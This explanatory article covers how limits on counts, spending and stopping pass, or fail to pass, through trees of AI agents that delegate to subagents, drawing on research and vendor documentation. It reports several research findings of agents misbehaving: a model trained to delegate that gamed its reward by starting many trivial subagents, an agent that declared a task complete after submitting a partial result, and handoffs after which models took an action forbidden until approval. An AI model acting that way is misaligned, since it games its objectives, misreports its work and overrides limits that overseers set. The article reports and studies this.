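# How Task Counts, Budgets and Stopping Conditions Pass Through Recursive Agent Delegation

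## Agents, subagents and the limits they carry

In recursive agent delegation, an AI agent hands part of its work to other agents, which can hand parts of theirs to further agents. Coding assistants and research tools use it for jobs too large for one agent, such as checking every file in a big program for the same fault.

Users often specify how many items they want, how much they will pay, or when the work should stop. Most of the agents that do the work receive only what another agent wrote for them, not the user's request, so a limit applies to them only if an agent repeats it or ordinary software enforces it from outside. Ending the work, staying within budget and producing the requested amount are separate requirements, and a run can meet one but fail another.

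### The model, the agent and the harness

A language model takes in text and produces text. It keeps no memory between calls, and it cannot open a file or search the web on its own. Models read and write in tokens, which are chunks of text, usually parts of words. *Context Window* estimates that a token averages about three quarters of a word, so 200,000 tokens hold around 150,000 words. Model use is billed in tokens, as the *ai coding dictionary* notes, and tokens also measure the context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. In *Subagents*, the software developer Simon Willison says that the largest context windows hold about a million tokens and that benchmarks often show better results below 200,000.

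An agent is a model that software, called the harness, runs in a loop. When the model needs a file, for example, it writes a request for a tool that opens files. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text for the model's next call. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) also includes deciding when to stop in its definition of the harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) requires an agent harness to have at least one limit, check or fixed routine that works whether or not the model follows instructions.

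Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the company's documentation for building agents on its Claude models, describes a run that starts with a request to fix failing tests. In the first turn the model runs the tests, and three fail. In the second it reads two files. In the third it edits the code and reruns the tests, which pass. The loop ends when the model then writes a reply with no tool call. Unless the developer sets a cap on turns or spending, a run continues until the model finishes. A maximum of two turns would have stopped this run before the edit, leaving the tests still failing.

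### One delegation, step by step

A subagent is an agent that another agent, its parent, starts to do part of the work. The root agent is the one that receives the user's request. It and all its descendants form a delegation tree. A parent starts a subagent by making an ordinary tool call.

Willison describes a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, delegated work. He had asked it to show individually changed characters in a darker red or green on the page of his blog that compares two versions of a chapter.

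1. **The parent writes a prompt.** Claude Code did not forward Willison's request. It wrote a new one, for a subagent whose job was to find the code behind the comparison page. The prompt listed four things to look for, some directories to search and some useful keywords. It did not mention darker colours or individual characters.
2. **The harness starts the child.** It opens a fresh context containing the child's standing instructions, its tools, the parent's prompt and usually the project's instruction file. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the parent's conversation and tool results stay behind. The exception is a "fork", a subagent that begins with a copy of the whole conversation.
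3. **The child works in its own context.** It runs its own loop of model calls and tool calls. In Willison's case it searched the files for a few seconds.
4. **A result comes back.** Only the child's final message reaches the parent. Here it was a summary that gave the file and line numbers of the relevant code, and the parent could then begin editing. A parent may condense such a report again before the user reads anything.

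The wording of a limit normally reaches the child only through the parent's prompt in step 1. If Willison had asked for at most three changed files, the child would have known about it only if the parent had included it in that prompt.

A parent can wait for a child's report or keep working and receive it later, and it can run several children at once. OpenAI describes much the same sequence for its coding agent Codex, which starts the subagents, passes on follow-up instructions, waits for all the requested results and returns one combined answer.

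Delegation becomes recursive when a subagent also has the tool that starts subagents. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) studies a design in which every subagent has the same tools as its parent, including this one. A subagent that meets a complicated item can therefore repeat all four steps with subagents of its own.

### Why developers use subagents

Agents delegate to subagents mainly to keep the parent's context small. A subagent can read dozens of files and return one paragraph, so the files take up no space in the parent's context. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* compares subagents to browser tabs, where a person can follow a side question without losing the main page.

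Speed is the other reason to use subagents. *The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes a session in which three subagents took roughly twelve, seven and five and a half minutes. Because they ran in parallel, the wait was about twelve minutes instead of nearly twenty-five. Garg nevertheless considers the separate contexts more valuable than the time saved. Twice in that session, the parent checked on a running subagent with a tool that returned the raw transcript, which put tens of thousands of tokens into the parent's context, where they stayed for every later turn. This is one engineer's account of one session, without exact token figures, but it shows how easily a parent can lose the benefit of separate contexts.

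There is some evidence that delegation also improves results. Lumer and colleagues tested their design on 199 questions that required combining information from many entries in documents of up to 4 million tokens. The design scored 81.36%, against 71.75% for a single coding agent using the same model, GPT-5. They took the single-agent score from another group's published work and did not measure what the extra agents cost. That cost is unlikely to be trivial, since every subagent makes its own model calls.

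### Task counts, budgets and stopping conditions

Suppose a user writes, "Find ten sources on when this bridge opened, spend at most 5 dollars, and stop when two sources agree." The request contains three kinds of limit. "Ten sources" is a task count, a quantity of work. "At most 5 dollars" is a budget, the amount of a resource that the work may use. "Stop when two sources agree" is a stopping condition, a rule for when the agent must stop.

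These limits can conflict. If the second and third sources give the same date, the stopping condition ends the work after three of the ten sources. If the money runs out at the sixth source and no two have agreed, the budget ends the work with neither the task count nor the stopping condition met. The wording leaves unclear whether the user would prefer ten sources or an early finish, so an agent has to guess.

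There are two ways to enforce a limit. The model can follow the text, or the harness can count.

Budgets are the limit best suited to the harness, because every model call passes through it and has a measurable price. In Anthropic's kit, a developer can set a maximum of, say, 5 dollars, and the harness ends the run once estimated spending reaches it. The final bill can be somewhat higher, which is called overshoot. The maximum is a software setting, so a user who types "at most 5 dollars" into the prompt gives the model an instruction but does not set the limit. This difference has cost people money, and *Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 confirmed incidents of overspending by agents in production.

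A task count is harder for the harness to enforce because the harness cannot tell what a source is. The model has to keep the tally unless a developer makes each source a separate record that code can count. Even then, the harness can enforce a maximum more easily than a minimum. If the task calls for ten sources, the harness can reject an eleventh, but if the model stops at nine, the harness can only detect the shortfall and have the model continue.

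Whether code can check a stopping condition depends on the condition. Deciding whether two passages agree usually takes judgement, so the model has to do it. But if each subagent returns the opening date in a fixed field, a line of code can compare the dates. Tests that pass or fail are even easier to check. Anthropic's *Glossary* points out that where no such check exists, the agent alone decides that it is finished.

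To follow a budget given in text, a model must be able to forecast how much more it will need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill by recording agents at work without a budget, replaying each recording turn by turn, and asking the same model how much more it would need to finish, or whether the task had become impossible. Five models were tested in four settings, and in all twenty combinations the model underestimated the remaining need more often than it overestimated it. On runs that eventually failed, the models mostly recognised the failure only in the last fifth of the run. The experiment did not test whether models obey a budget, and models newer than those it used, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 Instant, may forecast better. Still, an agent that underestimates its remaining need has little reason to economise until it is too late.

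In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), researchers told agents about a budget of 5 million tokens and also had the harness enforce it. Many runs used the whole budget, and the harness stopped them. When the researchers kept the budget in the instructions but switched off enforcement, some agents produced substantially better work, so the hard stop had reduced quality in those cases. Another run ended before producing the amount of work the task called for. A file-reading tool cut off its output at 50 KB, and the agent submitted a partial file of 49 answers and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens unspent.

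Developers therefore tend to use both methods for different jobs. UT Austin's lecture *Parallel subagents* has models solve the tasks while code controls the budgets, and recommends setting the limits before launching any workers. Anthropic similarly advises developers who prompt a model to delegate less to set hard limits as well, because the prompt "only steers Claude".

### Limits for one agent and limits for the whole tree

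A limit that the harness enforces can still fail to do what the user intended, because it may apply to each agent separately. The maximum number of turns in a subagent's definition works this way. The turn and token limits in Strands Agents, another toolkit for building agents, likewise apply to each invocation. If every agent may take 20 turns, a root agent and four subagents may take 100 in total, and each new agent adds up to 20 more.

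A tree-wide limit is one allowance that the root agent and all its descendants share. Anthropic's spending cap is tree-wide, so subagents' spending counts towards the same total. Once the total reaches the cap, the harness starts no new subagents and stops those still running in the background. For the user with the bridge, a tree-wide cap allows 5 dollars in all, while a per-agent cap allows 5 dollars for each agent.

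Limits on the number of agents also come in two forms. Some restrict how many can run at once, and others how many the tree can ever start. A limit on simultaneous agents protects the computer and slows spending, but it doesn't cap the total. An agent limited to five subagents at once can still start a hundred in batches of five. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* describes scripts that start subagents and have both limits. By default, a script can run up to 16 agents at once, to reduce the load on the user's machine, and 1,000 in total per run, to catch runaway loops.

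### How large a tree can grow

Two numbers determine the size of a full delegation tree. The fan-out, b, is the number of subagents that each agent starts. The depth, d, is the number of delegation steps from the root agent to the bottom layer, with the root at depth 0, which is also how OpenAI's *Subagents* counts it. The root starts b subagents, each of those starts b more, and so on, so layer k contains b^k agents. The total is

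N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1).

Multiplying the sum by b and subtracting the original sum leaves (b − 1)N = b^(d+1) − 1, because all the other terms cancel. Dividing by b − 1 gives the short form. This does not work for b = 1, where the tree is a single chain of d + 1 agents.

With a fan-out of 4 and a depth of 3, the layers contain 1, 4, 16 and 64 agents, for a total of 85, which matches the formula's result of (256 − 1)/3. A limit of 5 dollars per agent would allow the whole tree to spend 425 dollars.

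| Fan-out | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| 4 | 5 | 21 | 85 | 341 |
| 10 | 11 | 111 | 1,111 | 11,111 |

In the 85-agent tree, the bottom layer holds 64 agents, so lowering the maximum depth from 3 to 2 removes about three quarters of the tree. These figures are upper bounds, because in practice many agents do their share of the work themselves and start no subagents.

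For the bound to hold, b must include every subagent an agent starts over its lifetime, not only those running at the same time. An agent that starts four, reads their reports and then starts four more has a fan-out of 8. If every agent above the bottom layer did this, the tree of depth 3 would contain 585 agents, even though no agent ever had more than four subagents running at once.

A limit on depth therefore bounds the size of the tree only if fan-out is also limited. Lumer and colleagues cap the depth at 3 by default but let the fan-out depend on the workload. One of their example documents has 1,772 entries. With one subagent per entry, the tree has 1,773 agents, including the root, and is still two layers short of the cap.

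## What happens to a number in an instruction when the task is handed on

Every agent that starts subagents also writes their instructions. If its own request contains a task count, it has to decide what those instructions will say about the number. Suppose a root agent receives the request "find ten sources on when this bridge opened" and starts four subagents, one each for newspapers, council minutes, engineering journals and local histories. It can handle the ten in several ways:

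- It can copy the number. Every subagent then looks for ten sources, and the user may get forty.
- It can divide the number, for example into 3, 3, 2 and 2.
- It can drop the number and write "find sources in newspapers", which leaves each subagent to decide how many are enough.
- If the user wrote "up to ten", it can turn that maximum into a target by writing "find ten". A subagent that has found the only three good sources then has a reason to add seven weak ones.

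Copying the number is correct if the user wants ten sources from each archive. Dropping the number does little harm if the root agent picks the best ten from the results. Turning a maximum into a target is harder to defend, because it changes what the user asked for.

### Ten each or ten between them

Linguists have studied the same ambiguity in sentences about groups. "The agents found ten sources" can mean that each agent found ten, which is the distributive reading, or that they found ten between them. Champollion's handbook article *Distributivity, collectivity, and cumulativity* divides the second reading into two. In the collective reading the group acts as a unit, and in the cumulative reading the members' separate finds add up to ten.

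When a sentence could mean either one shared thing or one per person, people tend to prefer the shared reading. In one experiment that Champollion reviews, four out of five German speakers did not take sentences like "They built a raft" to mean a raft per person. The word "each" forces the per-person reading, but readers may have to backtrack when they reach it. An eye-tracking study found that they slowed down more at "carried one suitcase each" than at "carried one suitcase together". These findings suggest that a user who writes "have the agents find ten sources" usually means ten in total, though models may interpret the instruction differently.

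The subagents can't see this ambiguity in their own prompts. Each is told to "find ten sources", and for a single agent both readings mean the same thing. All four subagents can follow their prompts exactly and still deliver forty sources in total, although no agent chose the distributive reading.

The harm depends on whether the ten is a minimum or a maximum. If four agents each find at least ten sources, the group meets its minimum of ten but does extra work. If ten is the maximum for the whole group and each agent applies it separately, they can exceed it by thirty.

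### Ten sources in a tree of 85 agents

The error grows with depth. In the tree with a fan-out of 4 and a depth of 3, the bottom layer has 64 agents. If only those agents search and every parent copies the count, they look for 64 × 10 = 640 sources in total.

Even if each agent divides the number among its subagents, rounding up can raise the total. The root agent divides 10 by 4, gets 2.5 and rounds up, so it asks each of its four subagents for 3 sources. Each subagent divides 3 by 4 and rounds up to 1. Agents in the next layer cannot ask for less than one source, so they each pass on 1 again, and the 64 agents at the bottom look for 64 sources in total.

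| Layer that searches | Agents in the layer | Sources if parents copy | Sources if parents divide and round up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 40 | 12 |
| 2 | 16 | 160 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 640 | 64 |

For a count of n and a fan-out of b, repeated rounding up gives layer k a total of b^k × ⌈n/b^k⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". The excess is smaller than the number of agents in the layer, so it matters most when the count is small and the tree is large. A request for 1,000 sources in the same tree would produce 1,024, which few users would mind. Rounding down is worse for small counts, since 10 becomes 2, then 0, and no agent searches.

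Parents can avoid the excess by handing out whole-number shares that add up to the original total. The root divides ten sources among its four subagents as 3, 3, 2 and 2, and each of them starts one subagent per source. If the ten agents in layer 2 do the searching themselves, the job needs 15 agents instead of 85. This method also requires parents to start fewer subagents than they could.

Even whole-number shares that add up to ten do not guarantee ten different sources. If all four branches report the same newspaper article, the ten reports include only seven different sources. No subagent can see this from its own branch, so the agent or program that collects the reports has to remove the duplicates and ask for more. In the session that Garg examined, two of the four subagents worked in the same part of a program, and each had to learn the same architecture and testing conventions before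 it could begin. Garg describes repeated reading there, not repeated results, but agents that search the same material are more likely to return the same results.

Retries change the count again. If a parent replaces a subagent that seems to have failed, that share of the work doubles, and if the first report then arrives late, the results may double too. The limit on attempts is itself a task count, and it multiplies down a tree in the same way. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) describes a system whose orchestrator, the agent that hands out the tasks, must set a maximum of three attempts on every task. If every parent in the 85-agent tree could run each of its four subagents three times, and every run started its own subagents afresh, one parent could cause 12 runs and the bottom layer could reach 12³ = 1,728 runs.

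### What the subagent reads

When a parent agent's instruction contains a number, such as ten, an ordinary subagent in Claude Code normally learns about it only if the parent's prompt mentions it. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes this prompt as a message that summarises the task, and a summary can easily omit a number.

The harness loads the project's instruction file directly into most subagents, so the file's rules don't depend on a parent agent to relay them. If the file contained the rule "give ten sources for every historical claim", each of these subagents would read it word for word, and no parent could divide the count among them. Two built-in types, Explore and Plan, skip the file. Anthropic advises users to restate any rule that must reach a subagent in their request to delegate.

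OpenAI's agents can instead pass the parent's conversation on to a subagent. The parent controls how much the subagent inherits through a setting called fork_turns, and in Codex the default appears to be all of it. In *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user compared two machines after an overnight run. One had started 360 subagents from a long-running conversation, and it used 2.6 times as much of its allowance as the other, which had started 352 from a new conversation. Another participant had Codex inspect its own source code and reported that the setting defaults to "all". The usage comparison comes from one household, but Trellis' *v0.5.6* (2026), the release notes of a tool that supplies instruction files to coding agents, gives the same default.

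A subagent that inherits the conversation history can read the user's request, so it sees the number ten even if the parent leaves it out. But the subagent then has two instructions, the user's "find ten sources" and the parent's "search the newspapers". Nothing in the copied request indicates that ten is a total for the parent to divide among its subagents. The subagent may treat the number as background or look for ten newspaper articles.

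Trellis reported a case of this confusion with a different kind of rule. Its instruction file required agents to wait for every subagent they had started. A Codex subagent that inherited the transcript saw the parent's records of starting subagents, applied the rule to itself and began waiting, in effect for itself, with a timeout of eight minutes. Trellis added a line to the file requiring the main agent to pass on no history. The Codex developer jif-oai had noticed a similar hazard. Their code change, *Add MultiAgentV2 root and subagent context hints*, gave root agents and subagents separate guidance because a subagent could otherwise see guidance meant for its parent. Neither fix specifies how a subagent should read a number in the user's request.

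Some research systems show the subagent both its own task and the original question, and label each. *AOrchestra* (2026) puts the subagent's task first in the prompt, includes the original question "for reference" and instructs the subagent to focus on its own task. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) uses a similar layout but lets the subagent address the whole question "when necessary". These labels should make subagents less likely to copy a number from the original question by mistake, but a parent that wants three sources from a subagent still has to write "three" in the subagent's task.

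Developers may not be able to check what happened to a number when a task was handed on. OpenAI's API encrypts the messages between agents, including the prompt that starts a subagent. But Claude Code saves each subagent's transcript in a file, so a user can check what number, if any, the prompt included.

### Experiments on handoffs

Several experiments from 2026 test whether facts and constraints survive when one agent hands work to another. None of those described here gave a parent agent a task count and recorded how many items it then requested from each subagent, so they provide only indirect evidence about counts.

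The closest test is a relay experiment in Zeng (2026), *Faithful, Not Corrective*. Each message contained twelve invented facts about a project, including quantities such as a deadline in days, a port number and a budget. A model rewrote the message and passed it on, six times in a row, and another model then answered twelve questions from the final text alone. With a strong model as the relay, at least 97.3% of the answers were still right in every message format. With a small model of 1.5 billion parameters, the share fell to between 61% and 82%. Both relay models did best with ordinary prose and an instruction to convey every fact and keep numbers, names and codes verbatim, and the strong model lost no facts in that format.

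Zeng also replaced one name with a wrong one partway through the small model's relay, and the wrong name survived three more handoffs in 83% to 100% of cases. A changed count would probably persist just as reliably. If a parent agent changes ten to forty, the agents below it have no reason to suspect an error.

These results suggest that agents can copy instructions reliably, but the relay agents were told to repeat everything, whereas a parent that divides a job has to change the message. Zeng suspects that this difference explains why other studies found much larger losses, and cites one by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. The relay test also did not score quantities separately from names and prohibitions.

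Agents omit details when they delegate real work. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), models built AI agents, with an orchestrator describing the coding work to a subagent in two free-text fields. The researchers traced failures to their origin and found that in 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator knew a detail but never wrote it into any of its calls. The true figure may be higher, because a detail that arrived after the subagent had written the code did not count as lost. In compliance review, where most of the losses occurred, affected builds scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44.

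Passing on the full history can prevent this kind of loss. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compared a single agent with a chain of eight agents. The single agent kept its memory over eight attempts at a task, while each agent in the chain made one attempt and left a 300-character note for the next. The notes lost between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history. When each new agent received the complete record, the chain did as well as the single agent.

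A limit can also stay in the text but no longer be treated as binding. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this "constraint drift". In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured it for conditions that forbid an action until a requirement, such as approval, is met. A reviewing model identified the condition, a second call wrote a handoff, and a third chose an action without seeing the original policy. Over 1,296 runs, handoffs that carried the condition in full preserved it every time. Handoffs that deferred responsibility for it weakened or lost it in 76.7% of runs, and the last model chose the forbidden action in 60.8%. Repeated compression weakened or lost it in 97.2% of runs, though only 31.9% ended in the forbidden action.

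These percentages come from deliberately difficult handoffs. Sun and colleagues chose wordings likely to weaken the condition, simulated the repeated compression within a single response, and told the last model that mere caveats need not stop it. Ordinary systems may do better. The repairs are more useful to prompt writers. Without a repair, the model chose the forbidden action in 81.2% of runs. Adding only a label saying that the action must stop cut this to zero, whereas adding only the unmet requirement left it at 73.4%. By analogy, a parent that passes on "stop when two sources agree" should keep the word "stop", because mentioning only that two sources agree may not end the search.

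### Keeping the count in code

One way to keep a number from disappearing is to forbid rewording. The orchestrator in *Where Autonomy Belongs* must fill in fixed templates and copy the user's task description exactly. But if several agents receive the same full description, each also receives the full count.

The alternative is to take the count out of the prompts. Ehrlich and Blackman (2026), in *LCM*, describe two tools, LLM-Map and Agentic-Map, that apply one prompt to every item in a list. LLM-Map makes a single model call per item, which suits jobs such as sorting questions by topic. Agentic-Map starts a full subagent for each item, with tools of its own. Both work as follows:

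1. The parent writes the list to a file on disk, one item per line, usually with a short script.
2. It makes one tool call that names the file and supplies the prompt and a schema, which specifies the fields and data types that every answer must have.
3. The harness gives each item a status: pending, running, completed or failed. A worker locks an item before starting on it, so that no other worker can take the same one.
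4. The harness checks each answer against the schema. If the answer does not fit, the harness sends back a description of the error and asks for a correction. After a set number of retries, it marks the item as failed.
5. The harness writes the answers to a second file and returns a short reference to the parent.

The task count is now the number of lines in the file. Each worker's prompt concerns one item, so it contains no total to copy or divide. The harness can report that eight of ten items are complete and two have failed. OpenAI's Codex has a similar experimental tool that starts one subagent for each row of a spreadsheet file. Each subagent must report its result exactly once, and if one ends without reporting, Codex marks its row with an error.

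This method can't be applied directly to "find ten sources" because the list does not exist yet. If a file has ten lines that all say "find a source", ten agents might find the same one. A better plan is to list forty candidates from a search and have one worker check each for an opening date. A script can then remove repeated web addresses and keep the first ten usable sources. Ehrlich and Blackman also use scripts to combine results, which in their experience works better than another round of model calls.

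Volt's developers tested Volt, a coding agent with these tools, against Claude Code on OOLONG, a benchmark of questions that require combining information from across a long text. Both agents used Claude Opus 4.6. Volt averaged 74.8 and Claude Code 70.3, and Volt scored higher at every length from 32,000 tokens up. These averages exclude tasks where the model recognised the test data; with those tasks included, they are 74.3 and 72.0. The result is weak evidence that the tools caused Volt's lead, because the developers were testing their own agent and the two agents differ in other ways.

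Code cannot check whether the list the model builds is right. If the model's script misses half the entries in a document, the harness will process the other half and report every item as completed. The agent that submitted 49 answers after a tool cut off its view of a file could have made the same mistake here, by building its list from the part it could see. Similarly, a schema check can require the opening date to be a year, but it won't catch a mix-up between 1923 and 1932.

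Locks prevent two workers from taking the same line, but two lines can still lead to the same source. Items that fail permanently leave the total short, and someone has to decide whether to look for replacements. Subagents in Agentic-Map can also call Agentic-Map themselves, and each then builds its own list, where the same errors can occur. The same paper has a rule against endless delegation, but it does not cover the number of items in a list. The harness also does not check the prompt. If a parent applies "find ten sources" to each of 64 archives, the harness will record 64 completed items, and the user will have 640 sources.

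## How models choose how many subagents to start and how much to spend

A harness may cap the number of subagents, but the model usually chooses how many to start within that cap. It can start one with a tool call, or hundreds with a loop in a short program. The number depends heavily on the model's instructions and training. Telling an agent its budget can also change how much it spends, though test results differ on how much this helps.

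### Instructions about when to delegate

The same prompt can lead two models to make very different numbers of calls. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), GPT-5 and the open model Qwen3-Coder write programs that send pieces of a long text to a model in separate calls. The prompt, written for GPT-5, strongly encouraged these calls, and Qwen3-Coder tried to make one for everything, which meant thousands of calls for basic tasks. The researchers then added a warning for Qwen3-Coder that calls were expensive and that it should group its inputs, for example by sending 1,000 lines in 200 batches of five instead of making 1,000 calls.

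*The builder's guide to GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) advises developers to give instructions of this kind. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 has a "strong sense of the appropriate number of subagents", but that instructions can easily change how it delegates. A developer can tell it to start subagents only where the extra tokens would improve the result. OpenAI gives no measurements of how well this works. The model must still predict whether extra tokens will help, and models are poor at predicting even how many tokens they will need.

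### Recursive Language Models and their depth limit

In the design that Zhang and colleagues tested, a long text never has to fit into the root model's context. It works as follows:

1. The harness stores the text as a variable in a Python session. It shows the model only some basic facts, such as the length of the text and how to read parts of it.
2. The model writes code that cuts up the text and calls a model on the pieces.
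3. The harness runs the code, keeps the results in variables and shows the model a shortened version of whatever the code printed.
4. The model writes more code or gives its final answer.

The context size limits the root model to K/c turns, where K is the number of tokens the context holds and c is the number each turn adds. With GPT-5's 272,000-token context and 2,000 tokens per turn, that is 136 turns. But as Zhang and colleagues point out, each turn can launch any number of calls in a loop. Fan-out in this design is therefore unlimited unless the harness caps it.

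Depth does have a limit. At a maximum depth of 0, the model can run code but cannot call other models. At 1, it can also make ordinary model calls, which have no tools and cannot start further calls. Above 1, it can also start copies of the whole system, each with its own Python session. If a model at the maximum depth asks for another copy, the harness makes an ordinary model call instead. That call still returns an answer for the piece of text, but the tree grows no deeper.

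The best depth varied with the model and the task. These are scores out of 100 on two of the four benchmarks, one with questions about pairs of entries in a long text and one with questions about a program's source code.

| Maximum depth | GPT-5, pairs | GPT-5, code | Qwen3-Coder, pairs | Qwen3-Coder, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43.9 | 58 | 17.3 | 66 |
| 1 | 58.0 | 62 | 23.1 | 56 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 66 | 19.0 | 54 |
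| 3 | 76.0 | 58 | 21.1 | 44 |

GPT-5 improved with every extra level of delegation on the pairs task, where the amount of work grows with the square of the number of entries. Qwen3-Coder did best on the code questions when it could not delegate. Zhang and colleagues attribute its poor results at greater depths to syntax errors, which it often made at the root and its copies repeated.

Costs varied widely between runs. The median run cost less than giving the whole text to the model directly, but the average was higher because the model had trouble finding an answer in some runs. On the OOLONG benchmark, GPT-5 with a maximum depth of 2 cost an average of $1.10 per question, with a standard deviation of $3.25. A few runs must therefore have cost many times the average. Zhang and colleagues leave the problem of rapidly growing call costs to future work.

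In theory, a fixed depth limit also reduces the range of problems that recursion can solve. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that recursion to a constant depth can solve no more problems than one model that manages its context well, for example by summarising it. If the depth can grow with the problem, a model with a modest context can solve problems that take exponentially many steps. These results are about what is possible in principle, so they are compatible with GPT-5's gains at depths 2 and 3. The limit would matter little to most users, because a tree that takes exponentially many steps would exhaust any ordinary budget.

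### Training a model to delegate

*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) trained models to delegate using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and is updated to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Every agent in the tree runs the same model, so it learns to act as both parent and subagent.

Each agent works in a Python session with a function that starts a subagent. The agent chooses how many subagents to start, what each should do, what form the answers should take and whether the subagents run in parallel. The main experiments used three kinds of task: a crafting game in which ingredients may themselves need crafting, questions about long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons sessions, and research questions that require many web searches.

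The researchers limited the depth of the tree and the number of steps per agent. The maximum depth in the crafting game was 6 during training and 12 during testing, while it was 2 for the transcripts and 4 for web research. Each agent could take up to 25 steps, or 15 for the transcripts. A step is one block of code, so a single step can start many subagents. As with Recursive Language Models, these limits alone do not cap the number of agents.

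In the crafting game, a parent also gives each subagent a step budget. The suggested budget in the prompt is eight to ten steps for each level of crafting the item needs, so an item four levels deep should get about 32 to 40 steps.

#### How the reward works

Each agent, at every level, receives the reward

R = s + λ × (share of its own subagents that succeeded),

where s is its own success on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the delegation bonus. An agent without subagents gets no bonus. If λ is 0.4 and an agent succeeds along with three of its four subagents, it receives 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3. The crafting game can check exactly whether a subagent succeeded. For the other tasks, another model, GPT-5-mini, judged the subagents' work.

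The bonus depends on the share of subagents that succeed because rewarding each success encourages waste. If every success added 0.4, an agent could raise its reward from 1 to 5 by adding ten trivial subtasks. When Gandhi and colleagues tried a per-success bonus in the crafting game, the model learned to launch many subagents on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success rate on the real tasks fell sharply after 40 training steps. Training remained stable when the bonus was based on the share.

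Even so, the share leaves some incentive to delegate needlessly, though a smaller one. An agent can earn at most 1 by doing all the work itself, but it can earn 1.4 by adding one trivial subagent. In the main experiments, the researchers used the bonus only for the transcripts, to get delegation started, and set λ to 0 for the other two tasks.

The reward formula does not penalize using more tokens or starting extra agents. In web research, wasteful delegation could still lower the reward indirectly, because the judge had instructions to fail a subagent that passed on nearly its whole task without dividing it, even if the final answer was correct.

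Training then compares each agent's reward with the average root reward in other attempts at the same task. Subagents can greatly outnumber roots, so the method gives each layer of the tree the same total weight. If the layers contain 1, 4 and 16 agents, the root has a weight of 7, each agent in the next layer 1.75 and each agent at the bottom about 0.44. In a test on the crafting game, the full method solved 89% of tasks. It solved 75% without the weighting, and 79% when subagents received the root's score instead of their own.

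#### What the trained agents did

The trained recursive agents beat single agents trained on the same tasks. The token figures below cover only tasks where both kinds of agent succeeded or, for the transcripts, where both scored above zero. The crafting results are from the version in which the single agent had enough context for every task.

| Task | Single agent's score | Recursive agent's score | Single agent's tokens | Recursive agent's tokens |
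|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting game | 73% | 96% | 1,029,000 | 196,000 |
| Long transcripts | 20.3% | 32.0% | 15,100 | 324,800 |
| Web research | 24% | 40% | 19,900 | 561,400 |

The recursive agent used about 22 times as many tokens as the single agent on the transcripts and 28 times as many in web research. Using more tokens doesn't alone explain the better scores, at least on the transcripts. When the researchers let the single agent try each question 25 times and counted only its best attempt, it scored 29.1% and took about three times as many steps as the recursive agent.

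In the crafting game, the saving in money would be smaller than the saving in tokens. Almost all of the single agent's tokens were earlier text that the model had to read again at each step, and providers charge less for repeated text when they can store it between calls.

The agents also built deeper trees for harder crafting tasks, while nearly all successful runs on the transcripts used a single layer of subagents. In web research, the deepest branch averaged 2.9 levels on tasks that both kinds of agent solved and 4 on tasks that only the recursive agent solved. The limit was 4 levels, so it may have determined the second figure.

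Instructions still mattered after training. The prompt for the transcripts recommended splitting them into pieces of about 32,000 characters and told agents not to use subagents for anything shorter. At roughly four characters per token, a transcript of 175,000 tokens makes about 22 pieces, so the number of subagents came partly from a written rule. On a fourth, easier task, finding a single email that answers a question, the recursive agent learned faster at first, but the single agent had caught up by the end of training.

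### Telling an agent its budget

Agents can spend too little as well as too much. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave search agents separate allowances for web searches and page visits. With 100 of each per question, Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches and visited one or two pages on average, leaving most of its allowance unused. It made almost as many searches when it had only 30 of each.

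The researchers then added a message after every tool result that gave the amounts used and remaining, and general guidance on how to search at different budget levels. Adding the messages raised accuracy for all three models on all three benchmarks, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 12.8% with the messages and allowances of 10 searches and 10 page visits, about the same as the 12.6% it scored without the messages and with allowances of 100. It also cost less, at 6.8 cents per question instead of 9.9.

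With the same allowance of 10, however, the messages raised the cost from 5.2 to 6.8 cents per question and accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%. The agent did better partly because it used more of its allowance. This is an improvement for a user who wants thorough research, but a user who meant "at most 10" and hoped for less may find that the agent treats the maximum as a target.

Liu and colleagues also built a fuller system called BATS, which plans its searches and checks its answers according to the remaining budget. On the hardest of the three benchmarks, it scored 24.6%, against 12.6% for the ordinary agent. Much of this gain came from continuing to search after finding an answer that passed its own check. A version that stopped at that point scored 18.7%. The harness ended the run when an allowance ran out in all these experiments, so the results do not show whether an agent would have stopped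 by itself.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested this by stating a budget without enforcing it. The paper cites earlier studies, including Han and colleagues (2024), in which a token budget in the prompt shortened a model's written reasoning on single questions with little loss of accuracy. Its own experiment used an agent that repairs faulty Python functions over several turns. The stated budget was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, and each condition had 544 runs.

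| Condition | Tasks solved | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Cap stated but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Cap enforced but not mentioned | 53.5% | 630 |
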